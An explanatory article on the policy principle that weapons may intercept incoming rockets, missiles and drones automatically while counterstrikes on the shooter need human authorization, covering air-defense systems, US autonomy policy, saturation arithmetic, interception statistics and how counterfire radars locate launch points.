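# Automatic interception with human control of counterstrikes

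## The rule and the background it needs

Many armed forces have weapons that can detect an incoming rocket, missile or drone and shoot it down without a person approving the shot. Their radars can often also work out where the attack came from, so a computer could in principle aim a counterstrike about as fast as it aims an interception. A widely discussed safeguard allows automatic interception but requires a human decision before any counterstrike.

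### One rocket, two calculations

Private Dustin Clark had spent six months of quiet shifts at the US base in Basra, in southern Iraq, watching for rockets and mortar shells. One night the warning system went off, and within seconds Clark was tracking incoming rockets. He sounded the general alarm and kept tracking until after they hit. Lawrence (2009), in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, quotes a section sergeant on what the crew learns from the equipment: "We know where it's going to land, and where it came from." The sergeant said protecting the soldiers came first, but finding the people who fired was also "very important."

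The same radar track shows where a rocket will land and where it was launched. Once its motor has burned out, a rocket flies roughly like a thrown stone, so a computer that has measured part of the curve can extend it to the ground in both directions. People near the predicted impact point need to take cover, and there may be something there for an interceptor to protect. The launch point gives anyone who wants to hit the shooter a place to aim.

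C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), the system Clark was operating, supported both interception and the response to an attack. According to the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the system was meant to let base commanders attack a round in flight and to give them its launch point in real time so that they could choose the best "lethal or non-lethal response". At that stage, seven bases in Iraq had the sensors and alarms, but only one of them also had the gun that shoots rounds down.

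Interception and a response against the launch point can happen at the same time. Brigadier General McIntire, interviewed in Defense.info's *C-RAM* (2018), described crews intercepting a round while artillery, attack aircraft or local ground troops turned towards the launch point "for further investigation or defeat". The response can therefore be a patrol sent to investigate, which leaves open whether to shoot at all. When artillery responds, the launch point goes to a nearby unit's fire direction center, which turns target locations into orders for the guns, according to We Are The Mighty's *How the Army shoots down enemy mortars and rockets*. The program office's logo lists "Intercept" and "Respond" as separate pillars of the same defense, according to the U.S. Army's *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*.

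Under the split rule, machines may destroy incoming munitions automatically, but a human must authorize any strike on the shooter or enemy territory.

The "may" in the first half permits automatic interception but doesn't require it. An army can still involve a person in the decision if it has a few seconds to spare, as the US Army has done. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) describes a human operator certifying the target before the gun opens fire. The "must" in the second half makes human control of counterstrikes mandatory, but it doesn't specify which human. A sergeant at a console, a base commander or a head of government would satisfy the wording.

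### Some terms

Interception means destroying or diverting a munition or drone that is already on its way. A counterstrike is fire at the launcher, its crew, its supporting forces or the territory from which the attack came. Counterfire is a common type of counterstrike in which artillery or similar weapons shoot at the guns, mortars or rocket launchers that have just fired. A battery that shells the launch point ten minutes after a rocket attack is delivering counterfire. An air raid on the attacker's headquarters the next day is a different type of counterstrike, but the split rule covers both.

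A saturation attack sends so many munitions at once that the defense cannot handle them one by one. The threshold depends on the defender as much as on the attacker, since ten rockets in a minute may overwhelm one crew but not another. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That averages around 170 drones a day, but an attacker who wants to overwhelm a defense will send many of them at once. Having a person approve every shot gets harder to sustain as those numbers rise.

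### Approving a shot and stopping one

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system can still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the missile. A "specific group" means a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, and not any aircraft of a given model.

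An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it. If its design also lets an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The directive classes supervised weapons as fully autonomous because they select their own targets while a person watches. People often describe them instead as the middle of three levels, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* does.

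Academic writers tend instead to distinguish between a human "in the loop," who must approve before the weapon fires, and a human "on the loop," who supervises and can only stop it. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing, perhaps because he has fainted, is distracted or cannot understand the screen. The weapon still fires only if the human is on the loop.

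The same hardware can choose targets automatically or leave the choice to a person. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, gave the 80,000 Hours podcast the example of a US warship whose air and missile defenses have an automated mode. The crew switches it on when missiles may come from several directions with almost no time to react, and the ship's computer then detects the threats and shoots them down. With the mode off, the crew picks each target for the same missiles. Just Security gives a similar example, the Altius attack drone from the defense company Anduril. The drone can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final call on each target.

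The split rule does not require human supervision of interception, so it allows interception with a human on the loop or without one. US policy is stricter on this point. For a counterstrike, the rule requires a human in the loop. A lieutenant who watches a countdown to return fire and could press "stop" has not authorized the counterstrike in the sense the rule requires.

Selecting a target and approving a shot can also be separate decisions. An officer who orders fire on a particular rocket battery has made the decision the rule requires, even if software then times every round. The harder case is software that picks the launch point as a target and passes it straight to a gun. Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover such software, because it makes the decision to strike and people still associate the category with the drone or missile that does the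 damage. Whether or not the Pentagon accepts that proposal, the split rule needs something similar. If the rule applied only to the gun, an army could fully automate its counterstrikes without owning a gun that anyone would call autonomous.

### Three dangers behind the second half

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or scope, through heavier weapons, new kinds of targets, or spread to more territory or more countries. It can be deliberate, or it can result from steps that each looked modest to the people who took them. For example, a rocket lands in an empty field, and the return fire kills the crew that launched it and a family next door. Their government may never have ordered the rocket, but it now faces a public angry about the deaths. Scharre thinks human control matters especially where escalation is a risk, because a commander can give soldiers a vague instruction,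 such as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war", and they will do their best to apply it to their situation. He is unsure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he grants that they might.

A flash war is escalation between automated systems that happens too fast for people to follow or interrupt. Scharre takes the idea from stock markets, where trading programs reacting to one another within milliseconds have caused sudden "flash crashes". Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and each has wired its radar directly to its guns. If a stray shell crosses the border, the other side's radar finds the launch point and its guns fire at it. The first army's radar and guns then respond in the same way. Each side's system treats the other's reply as a new attack, and no person has decided anything since the systems were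 switched on. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre points out that two armies at war have nobody to suspend the fighting. This is an argument from analogy, and Scharre expects large-scale fighting at machine speed to be several decades away. Countries have had automatic air and missile defenses since at least the 1980s, but have rarely used the automated modes in combat.

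Catalytic provocation is an act by a third party meant to draw two others into fighting each other. It does not require a malfunction or great speed. Imagine two states, North and South, that have just agreed a ceasefire, and an armed group that wants the war to resume. The group drives a truck a few miles into South, launches one rocket at a base in North, and leaves. North's radar locates the launch point correctly but cannot identify who fired. If North's guns return fire automatically, they shell the territory of a state that did not attack, and South, which knows only that it is under fire, has every reason to shoot back. A human officer might also be fooled, but could ask who would gain from firing a single rocket so soon after a ceasefire.

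### Where the rule comes from

No treaty contains the split rule. Since 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly harmful arms, including in an expert group. In 2023 the United Nations set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the talks have missed their main goals, partly because the participants disagree about how to define these weapons. The split rule is better understood as a design principle drawn from military practice and national policy, and its two halves have different bases.

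The permission to intercept automatically is supported by decades of practice and some written policy. Directive 3000.09 requires top Pentagon officials to review most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks.

The requirement that a human authorize the counterstrike has less support in written policy. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a much looser standard. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Scharre likewise says that senior US officers strongly believe in keeping a human "in the loop", but that this is not official policy. It seems the Pentagon could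 therefore approve a weapon that returns fire by itself without violating its own directive, if the weapon passed the senior review. Day to day, human control of counterstrikes depends mostly on practice, such as leaving the response to the base commander, and on rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom forces may use force and who may approve it.

The definitions given here are those of the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and some of the wording may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that.

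## How automatic interception works

The first half of the split rule lets a machine destroy an incoming munition by itself, but the shot follows a series of smaller decisions. Software makes some of them in the seconds before firing, and people made the rest hours or months earlier, when they chose the settings.

### One engagement, step by step

To defend a base against rockets, C-RAM links existing radars, a command system and alarms to a land-based version of the US Navy's Phalanx gun, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

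The first step is detection, in which the radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. Software then has to separate the echoes of possible threats from those of birds, rain and hills. Engineers set in advance how strong an echo must be to count as a detection. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, while a higher one delays the detection of real rockets. At this stage there is no interception for an operator to stop, so the operator can intervene only by switching the weapon off.

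The software tracks a target by joining successive echoes into a path, which gives its position, speed and direction. Each new echo improves the estimate, so a crew that waits gets better data but has less time to use it.

Next the system classifies the object. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a study of 28 air defense systems, describes how systems compare the object's path with approved engagement zones, which take account of the known flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but a friendly aircraft may not answer because its equipment can fail. Mortar rounds are fairly easy to classify because few other objects fly like them. A drone that flies at the speed of a light aircraft is harder. Patriot batteries made classification mistakes in 2003 and shot down friendly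 aircraft. An operator who doubts the classification can hold fire at this step, but needs some other information to base the doubt on.

The computer then predicts the area where an unpowered rocket will land. It can't predict the exact point because every track contains errors. The system treats the rocket as a threat if this area overlaps a zone that people have marked for protection, and otherwise can let it land. Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, saves interceptors this way. A cruise missile or drone can turn, so it has no fixed impact point, and the software has to judge the threat from its course and distance.

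An attack on Kabul airport in August 2021 shows how much this test matters when judging a system's performance. Defense Daily reported that of five rockets aimed at the airfield, the land-based Phalanx shot down one, three landed outside, and one landed inside without endangering anyone. The gun stopped a fifth of all the rockets, but if the one it shot down would also have landed inside, it stopped half of those headed there.

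Whoever draws the protected zones decides in advance who gets defended. An orchard may count as open ground in winter and be full of pickers in September. The supply of interceptors can also affect who gets defended. In July 2026 Pentagon officials were warning about dwindling interceptor stocks for Patriot and THAAD, two US missile defense systems. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) asked the former Israeli general Eran Ortal how interception policy might change. If an army becomes more selective about what it intercepts, someone changes the zones or the threshold, and the same automatic system lets through rockets it would have stopped the week before.

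When several threats are in the air, the command computer ranks them and assigns a weapon to each. Bode and Watts explain that it does this using engagement parameters that people programmed beforehand. An operator can change the ranking if there is time to read it.

Firing is the step where it matters whether the operator is in the loop or on it. A gunner can stop a burst early but can't stop the shells already in the air. The land-based Phalanx therefore uses rounds that self-destruct at a certain altitude, which Kenney says reduces injuries on the ground. Raytheon, the gun's manufacturer, warned in its 2007 slides that the Navy's standard ammunition "could be lethal" on the ground.

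In the last step, assessment, the radar checks whether the target is still flying. Phalanx does this itself and then ceases fire, according to FAS. If the target has survived and there is time, the system shoots again. If there won't be time for a second shot, a defender can fire two interceptors at the start. If each had an independent 80% chance of hitting, the chance of at least one hit would be 96%. The real chance can be lower because both interceptors can fail for the same reason. In 2026, according to Airwars, several interceptors failed to bring down one Iranian missile, and the direct hit killed at least nine people in Israel.

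### Which systems fire without approval

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) call it "management by consent" when an operator must approve each action and "management by exception" when the operator supervises and can veto actions. They prefer management by consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when almost no time remains.

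**Phalanx** is a shipboard gun with its own radar. According to the U.S. Navy, it can handle every step from search to kill assessment by itself. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, "either autonomously or under manual command", according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. The newer Block 1B version has control stations where operators can look at a target before engaging it, according to RTX's *Last line of defense*. Bode and Watts quote two British government descriptions of the country's own use of Phalanx. UK military doctrine mentions automatic destruction of rockets within "very limited parameters". Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence in 2014, told Parliament that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Both could be true if the ministry counts switching the gun to automatic as the authorization.

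According to Raytheon's slides, the land-based Phalanx can run with a person in the loop, autonomously, or as part of a larger network. So the gun can fire without a person approving each shot, though the US Army has an operator certify the target first.

Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, includes radars, computers and several kinds of missile. It has an automatic mode like the one in Scharre's warship example, which could also shoot down crewed aircraft, as Breaking Defense points out. Because crewed aircraft are not munitions, a navy following the split rule would have to exclude them from the automatic mode, either in the settings or by leaving the mode off when they might be around.

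ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, along with Phalanx and Aegis, among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. This capability doesn't show which mode a particular battery is using at any given time, and armies have good reason not to disclose that.

Public descriptions of the operator's role in Iron Dome conflict. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the human role, if there was one, was to accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that the system offers a chance for human override. Bode and Watts cite both. Neither description settles whether the system fires if the operator does nothing, so we can't say with confidence whether the operator is in the loop or on it.

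**Trophy** is an Israeli system that protects tanks and other vehicles by destroying anti-tank rockets and missiles just before they hit. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 meters away at 250 meters per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve or veto a shot. The crew instead decides whether to have the system on, for instance when friendly infantry are walking beside the tank. Bode and Watts left vehicle protection systems out of their catalogue, although they note that these have autonomous features too.

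Public sources describe what these systems can do much better than how crews use them. Bode and Watts warn that many technical details are secret, that rules of engagement keep changing, and that an army may have a system with an automatic mode but not use that mode. Manufacturers and ministries also have reasons to overstate or understate autonomy, depending on whether they are addressing customers or a parliament.

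### The time budget

A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. This happens at a distance in kilometers of roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. The constant allows for the curve of the Earth and the atmosphere bending radio waves slightly downwards.

With the radar at a height of 20 meters and the missile at 5 meters, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes about 31 seconds.

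The crew doesn't get all of that time to decide. Suppose the system needs 5 seconds to build a track and classify it, and the ship wants to destroy the missile at least 2 km away, since debris from a closer hit could still strike it. An interceptor averaging 600 meters per second takes about 3 seconds to fly those 2 km. That leaves about 77 seconds for a human decision against the slower missile and 20 against the faster one. These allowances are made up, but changing them by a few seconds doesn't affect the result much. Twenty seconds is enough for an alert person to approve one shot.

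A last-ditch gun, by contrast, leaves only seconds to respond. A missile 2 km away arrives in less than 7 seconds at the lower speed and just over 2 at the higher. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships, describes such weapons as made for responses that "exceed human reaction times".

A propeller-driven Shahed, by contrast, flies at around 50 meters per second and would take over nine minutes to cover the same 28 km, so speed alone is a weak reason to shoot at it automatically. Speed is a stronger reason when drones are faster. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) puts Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 at roughly three times the propeller model's speed, which would cut the time to about three minutes.

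### What happens as the salvo grows

In this example, the ship has one operator, who needs 8 seconds per target to look at the track, check for friendly aircraft and approve the shot. The table shows how many missiles get no decision in time if they all come over the horizon together.

| Missiles in the salvo | Undecided at 300 m/s | Undecided at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
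| 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 11 | 18 |
| 40 | 31 | 38 |

The operator can approve interception of at most nine slow missiles or two fast ones, however many arrive. Halving the approval time to 4 seconds per missile raises those limits to nineteen and five, but the attacker can respond by firing more missiles.

Missiles that arrive one after another create a less obvious problem. If a new one appears every 5 seconds and each approval takes 8 seconds, the operator falls another 3 seconds behind with every missile. Against the slower type, decisions come in time for the first 24 missiles but not for the 25th. The crew could handle almost two minutes of attack and wrongly conclude that the procedure works. Against the faster type, the decision on the sixth missile already comes too late.

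The operator could approve targets in groups, such as everything flying fast and low in the northern sector. One decision would then cover the whole salvo, but the software would pick the individual targets, so the approval would be hard to distinguish from switching on the automatic mode.

In automatic mode, this operator can veto shots but can still examine only nine tracks, or two, before the ship has to fire. The ship fires at every unexamined track, including any that the computer has misclassified, whereas requiring approval would let the unexamined missiles through.

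Automation removes only the delay for approval. A ship that has 16 interceptors ready to fire and shoots two at each incoming missile runs out after eight missiles, whether or not it fires automatically.

### What the interception rates count

The many interception rates from the wars of 2025 and 2026 describe whole national air defenses and do not separate automatic shots from approved ones, so they are at best indirect evidence about automation. They also depend a lot on who counted.

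Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025. Calcalist credits most of the interceptions to Israel's Arrow 3 and David's Sling and to the American THAAD and Aegis systems. In *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025), the Israel Ministry of Defense reported a success rate of 86% for ballistic missiles and over 99% for drones. Nine months later, the Israeli military put the missile rate for the same campaign at roughly 80%, according to Ynet's *Day 20*.

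Interception rates are hard to measure partly because some missiles fail on their own. Between 59 and 64 of Iran's 550 missiles struck Israeli soil, according to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*. If a quarter of the missiles malfunctioned, as the center assumes, the defenses stopped 84% to 86% of the rest. If half malfunctioned, as about half had in an earlier attack, the rate falls to between 77% and 79%. The number of launches can also be in dispute. Iranian officials said they fired 200 missiles in October 2024, while an Israeli spokesman first counted about 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the other 20 may have failed.

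In the 2026 war, the Israeli military reported an interception rate of 92% against more than 400 missiles, according to JNS's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* (2026). An analyst in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* counts 39 failures up to March 27: 9 hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads, which scatter many small bombs. Leaving out the cluster cases would raise the rate to about 98%, so readers need to know whether a reported rate includes them.

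The 92% figure was not measured under saturation. According to Shoval (2026), in *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion*, Iran had prepared to fire several barrages of dozens of missiles a day, but after several days it was firing about 10 missiles a day in total. Freddy Khoueiry, one of The New Arab's other experts, thinks Israeli strikes inside Iran helped reduce the number. With so few missiles arriving at once, a person could probably have approved every shot.

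Ukraine faces far larger numbers. Its General Staff reported stopping 77% of jet-powered Shaheds and 91% of other drones during one week in late November 2026, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The total for that week, nearly 1,600 of over 1,900 drones, includes drones that Ukraine "suppressed" as well as those it shot down, according to УНН's *Генштаб повідомив, скільки над Україною вдалося збити російських повітряних цілей протягом тижня* (2026). Suppression generally means jamming, and a jammed drone can still crash into a house. Decoys also complicate the count. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists them together with attack drones, although a decoy that draws fire has served its purpose.

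Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop, which an overall interception rate barely shows. In June 2026 Ukraine intercepted 89% of everything Russia launched but only 40% of the ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026). Welsch gives 28% for July. From September to November Ukraine intercepted 8%, according to a Kyiv Post analysis cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). That was 26 of 331 missiles, and the 331 is an estimate by open-source researchers, as 24 Канал's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026) explains.

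The interception rate for ballistic missiles fell to 17% in April 2026, but slow approval doesn't seem to be the main cause. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) linked the drop to a shortage of Patriot missiles after heavy use in the Iran war, and an automatic mode doesn't help when a launcher is empty. Welsch adds that Russia has made its ballistic missiles' final dive steeper.

Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones depends on the type of drone and how well the defense has adapted, as well as on the number launched. The rate fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% in October, in a year with 15 nights of more than 500 drones, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. That decline looks like saturation, but Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* reports that the rate rose to 84% in November although Russia launched more drones, including 596 in one night. In July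 2026, Russia sent fewer drones than in June, yet the rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, which Welsch attributes mainly to faster models.

Ukraine also avoids the one-operator problem by using many operators. Its defense ministry credits interceptions to fighter aircraft, army aviation, missile units, mobile fire groups, drone operators and electronic warfare crews. A hundred crews that each approve their own shots can make roughly a hundred times as many decisions as the lone operator on the ship, if they don't all pick the same target. However, Ukraine is short of the people needed for this approach.

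Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can find and destroy a Russian drone in flight without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. The article argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire. It gives no casualty figures to show this, though the arithmetic above supports the claim. Such autonomy is still rare in Ukraine, where most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and automate tasks like steering in the last seconds.

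High-energy lasers, such as Israel's Iron Beam, ease the shortage of interceptors because they can keep firing as long as they have power and cooling. But the beam has to stay on one drone until it burns through. Suppose a laser needs 4 seconds per drone and works at ranges from 5 km down to 500 meters. Propeller drones flying at 50 meters per second spend 90 seconds in that band, so the laser can destroy 22 of them. Jet drones flying three times as fast spend 30 seconds there, so it can destroy seven. If an operator took 8 seconds to approve each shot, starting only once the drones were in range and approving the next shot while the laser fired, the totals would fall to ten and three.

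## How the shooter is located and a counterstrike authorized

A defender who has shot down a shell, or taken cover from it, still has its radar track. A computer can calculate the launch point from that track within seconds. A counterstrike then requires a series of checks and approvals, which take minutes at best and can take days if the launch point is in another country.

### Running the trajectory backwards

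US Army brigades use a truck-mounted radar, the AN/TPQ-53, to find the guns, mortars and rocket launchers that have fired at them. Like C-RAM, it supplies the launch point and the predicted impact point, according to the US Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 SAR* (2019). The radar detects the shell in flight, so it can locate a gun behind a hill, where guns are usually placed.

The US Army manual *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015) describes how two older radars, the AN/TPQ-36 and AN/TPQ-37, detect and track shells. The radar sweeps a "search fence" of beams along the skyline. When an object crosses the fence, the software measures its speed, height, range and direction, predicts where it should be a moment later, and aims another beam there to check that it is flying like a shell. If it is, the AN/TPQ-36 tracks it for 3 to 5 seconds and the longer-range AN/TPQ-37 for 5 to 8. The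 newer AN/TPQ-53 scans its whole fence so often that it can build a track without the checking beam.

The software now has a handful of positions, each slightly wrong, and looks for the one trajectory that fits them best. If there were no air, the trajectory would follow two equations:

x = x₀ + ut

z = z₀ + wt − ½gt²

Here x is the distance along the ground, z is the height, t is the time, u and w are the forward and upward speeds when t is zero, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. The software fits the curve by choosing x₀, z₀, u and w to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measurements. It then traces the curve back in time to where it meets the ground. The software also has to allow for drag, which slows real shells by an amount that varies with the type of round.

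Suppose the fit puts a shell 1,200 meters up, moving forward at 300 meters per second and climbing at 220. The second equation puts it at ground level 4.9 seconds earlier, and the first puts that point about 1,475 meters back along its path. If the ground there is 10 meters higher than the software assumed, the true launch point is about 11 meters closer, so the crew needs an accurate map as well as a good radar. *Reactive counterfire* (Taylor and Hojnicki, 2018) gives the time standards for a radar crew: 10 seconds if digital maps supply the height, 20 if the operator corrects it by hand, and 60 if someone has to pass the correction by voice.

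### How far off the launch point can be

Distance magnifies any error in direction. If the radar's aim is off by a twentieth of a degree, the measured position is off by about 9 meters at 10 km and 26 meters at 30 km.

A short track makes the estimate of the shooter's position less accurate because the software has to extend a small piece of curve a long way. In the simplest case, it has two measurements taken T seconds apart, each off by about 10 meters, and has already allowed for gravity. Extending the line back another 4 seconds gives a typical error of 10 × √((1 + 4/T)² + (4/T)²) meters. The error is 16 meters for an 8-second track, 22 for 4 seconds, 36 for 2 seconds and 64 for 1 second. A real radar takes more measurements, which reduces all these errors, but a short track is still less accurate than a long one.

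The method also assumes that nothing except gravity and air acted on the munition before the radar detected it. A rocket breaks this assumption while its motor burns. That may be why the manual allows the older radars an error of 70 meters for long-range rockets at close range, compared with 35 meters for shells. If a guided munition has already turned, the calculation will give the wrong launch point. A drone can fly around a town before it attacks, and the older radars' software rejects anything that doesn't fly like a thrown object. Finding where a drone took off requires other evidence, such as a longer track from several radars.

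For the AN/TPQ-53, the manual gives the accuracy as a circular error probable, the radius around the true position within which half of the calculated launch points should fall. Against a 155 mm gun, the radius is 30 meters or 0.3% of the range when the radar covers a 90-degree sector, and 75 meters or 1% of the range when it rotates to cover all directions. The table uses the larger value in each case, as the manual does with the same kind of figures for the older radars.

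| Distance to the gun | Error, 90-degree sector | Error, all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 30 m | 75 m |
| 10 km | 30 m | 100 m |
| 20 km | 60 m | 200 m |
| 30 km | 90 m | beyond the stated range |

At 20 km, the 60-meter circle covers a little over one hectare and the 200-meter circle more than twelve, and half of the time the launch point lies outside the circle. For the older radars, the radius that contains 90% of launch points is about two and a half times the radius that contains 50%. If the AN/TPQ-53's errors follow a similar pattern, one launch point in ten at this distance would be wrong by more than 150 meters in the narrow mode and more than 500 in the all-round mode. The manual suggests the all-round mode for protecting a large fixed site, so a base that expects rockets from any side gets the less accurate launch points.

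Those are design figures. The Army's test command ran the radar for 500 hours in June 2015 while crews fired 1,542 projectiles, and the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) evaluated the results in *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015). The radar met its accuracy requirement in most conditions, but not when it was watching a 90-degree sector and several guns fired together. When mortars fired in quick volleys, it often produced no launch point, possibly because several shells close together looked like one large object, such as an aircraft.

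The radar also reported weapons that did not exist. The Army's limit was one false target per 12 hours. The normal 90-degree mode averaged 0.7 and the all-round mode 0.5, but a mode meant for short ranges averaged 6.6. In one 1.8-hour stretch, the short-range mode produced 23 false targets, so a gun that fired at every reported launch point would have shelled 23 places from which nothing had been fired. Near an airfield, the normal mode's rate rose to 6 per 12 hours. According to DOT&E, an operator cannot distinguish a false target that the radar reports as normal from a real one, and units could fire at places with no enemy. The Army planned software changes to reduce these errors, so current rates may well be lower than those of the 2015 radar.

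### What a launch point leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate launch point shows only where a projectile was fired from, and nothing in the radar track shows which army owns the weapon. The AN/TPQ-53 classifies projectiles as mortar, artillery or rocket, but in the 2015 test it often labeled single rockets and artillery shells as mortar rounds, its default category.

Staff draw a "censor zone" around friendly guns, and the radar then reports nothing from inside it. According to the US Army manual, this is true even if an enemy weapon inside the zone is shelling a unit the radar is supposed to protect. A launch point is therefore labeled "hostile" based on a map that somebody drew and an assumption about who is on the other side of the line. That assumption is nearly always right between two armies in trenches, but it is much less reliable in a valley where two rival militias and the host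 country's army all have mortars.

Identifying the crew does not show who gave the order. Soldiers sometimes fire without permission, and a state may supply an armed group with rockets without choosing its targets. Video of the launch, markings on fragments or intercepted radio calls can help determine this, but collecting and checking this evidence may take from minutes to weeks.

### From launch point to shot

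In a US brigade, the radar sends the launch point to a counterfire cell, a few soldiers who process such targets. Taylor and Hojnicki write that the brigade's operations staff clear the ground and the air while the cell works on the target, and that once somebody has approved the mission, it goes to the artillery battalion's fire direction center, which picks the guns.

Part of the decision to shoot back is already automatic. Staff can draw a "critical friendly zone" around a headquarters or a camp. If the radar's computer predicts that a round will land inside it, the radar automatically sends a call for fire on the launch point unless the operator overrides it. This call is a request that goes with the highest priority to the fires cell, the staff who coordinate artillery, and they can refuse it. The radar operator is therefore on the loop for the request, while someone else remains in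 the loop for the shot. Staff can also mark areas from which they expect the enemy to fire, and a launch point in one of these also triggers a request.

The target check begins by establishing whether there is a weapon at all. Software helps by merging reports when several radars have tracked the same shell, and soldiers compare the launch point with earlier attacks and known enemy positions. They also need to decide whether the target is worth shooting at. Commanders settle part of this beforehand with target selection standards, which set how accurate and recent a location must be, and an attack guidance matrix, which matches types of target with weapons. In the exercises that Taylor and Hojnicki observed, units that had not received this guidance often relied on their fire-control software's default settings for the weapon and the intended effect, with poor results.

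Clearing the ground means making sure no friendly patrol is near the launch point and the shells won't land in a neighboring unit's area without that unit's consent. Clearing the air means keeping helicopters and drones out of the shells' path. Checking for civilians is harder because they don't report their positions to a headquarters. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. To apply that test, an officer needs to know what is around the launch point, and the larger the radar's error, the wider the area to check. A drone overhead could show whether the coordinate is in a field or a schoolyard.

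Software is taking over more of the clearing. The 4th Infantry Division has built a tool that shows all aircraft flight paths in one picture and helps staff plan artillery fire around them, which they used to do by hand (Breaking Defense, 2026). The US Army's *When Seconds Count* describes similar software that combines airspace limits, artillery plans and the positions of friendly units. Both are part of a new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The AN/TPQ-53 was feeding its tracks directly into NGC2 by November 2025, according to *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025).

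A person still sends the order to shoot. At a division exercise in May 2026, NGC2 software passed target data to the artillery's own software, and a fire support officer then sent the mission to the guns, according to the US Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026). How soon the rest of the Army gets the system depends on funding, an Army commander told Ceder (*Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

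A radar can also send launch points straight to the computer of one artillery battery, through a link called a quickfire channel. The US Army manual requires "positive controls" on such a channel so that the unit still clears each mission. If a unit dropped those controls and let the battery's computer issue the fire order, it would have the radar-to-gun link that the split rule forbids, built mostly from equipment that brigades already own.

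### Whether the launcher is still there

Taylor and Hojnicki worked at an Army training center in Hohenfels, Germany, where units from the US and allied countries practice counterfire. Over a year, these units averaged about 12 minutes from radar detection to the first shot.

The Army's time standards cover only a small part of that time. The radar crew has 10 to 60 seconds, and the artillery battalion has 100 to 140 seconds to process the mission, aim and fire, for a total of 110 to 200 seconds. The brigade's work in between has no time standard. In the exercises, it must have taken most of the other nine or ten minutes, though slow gun crews probably account for some of that time.

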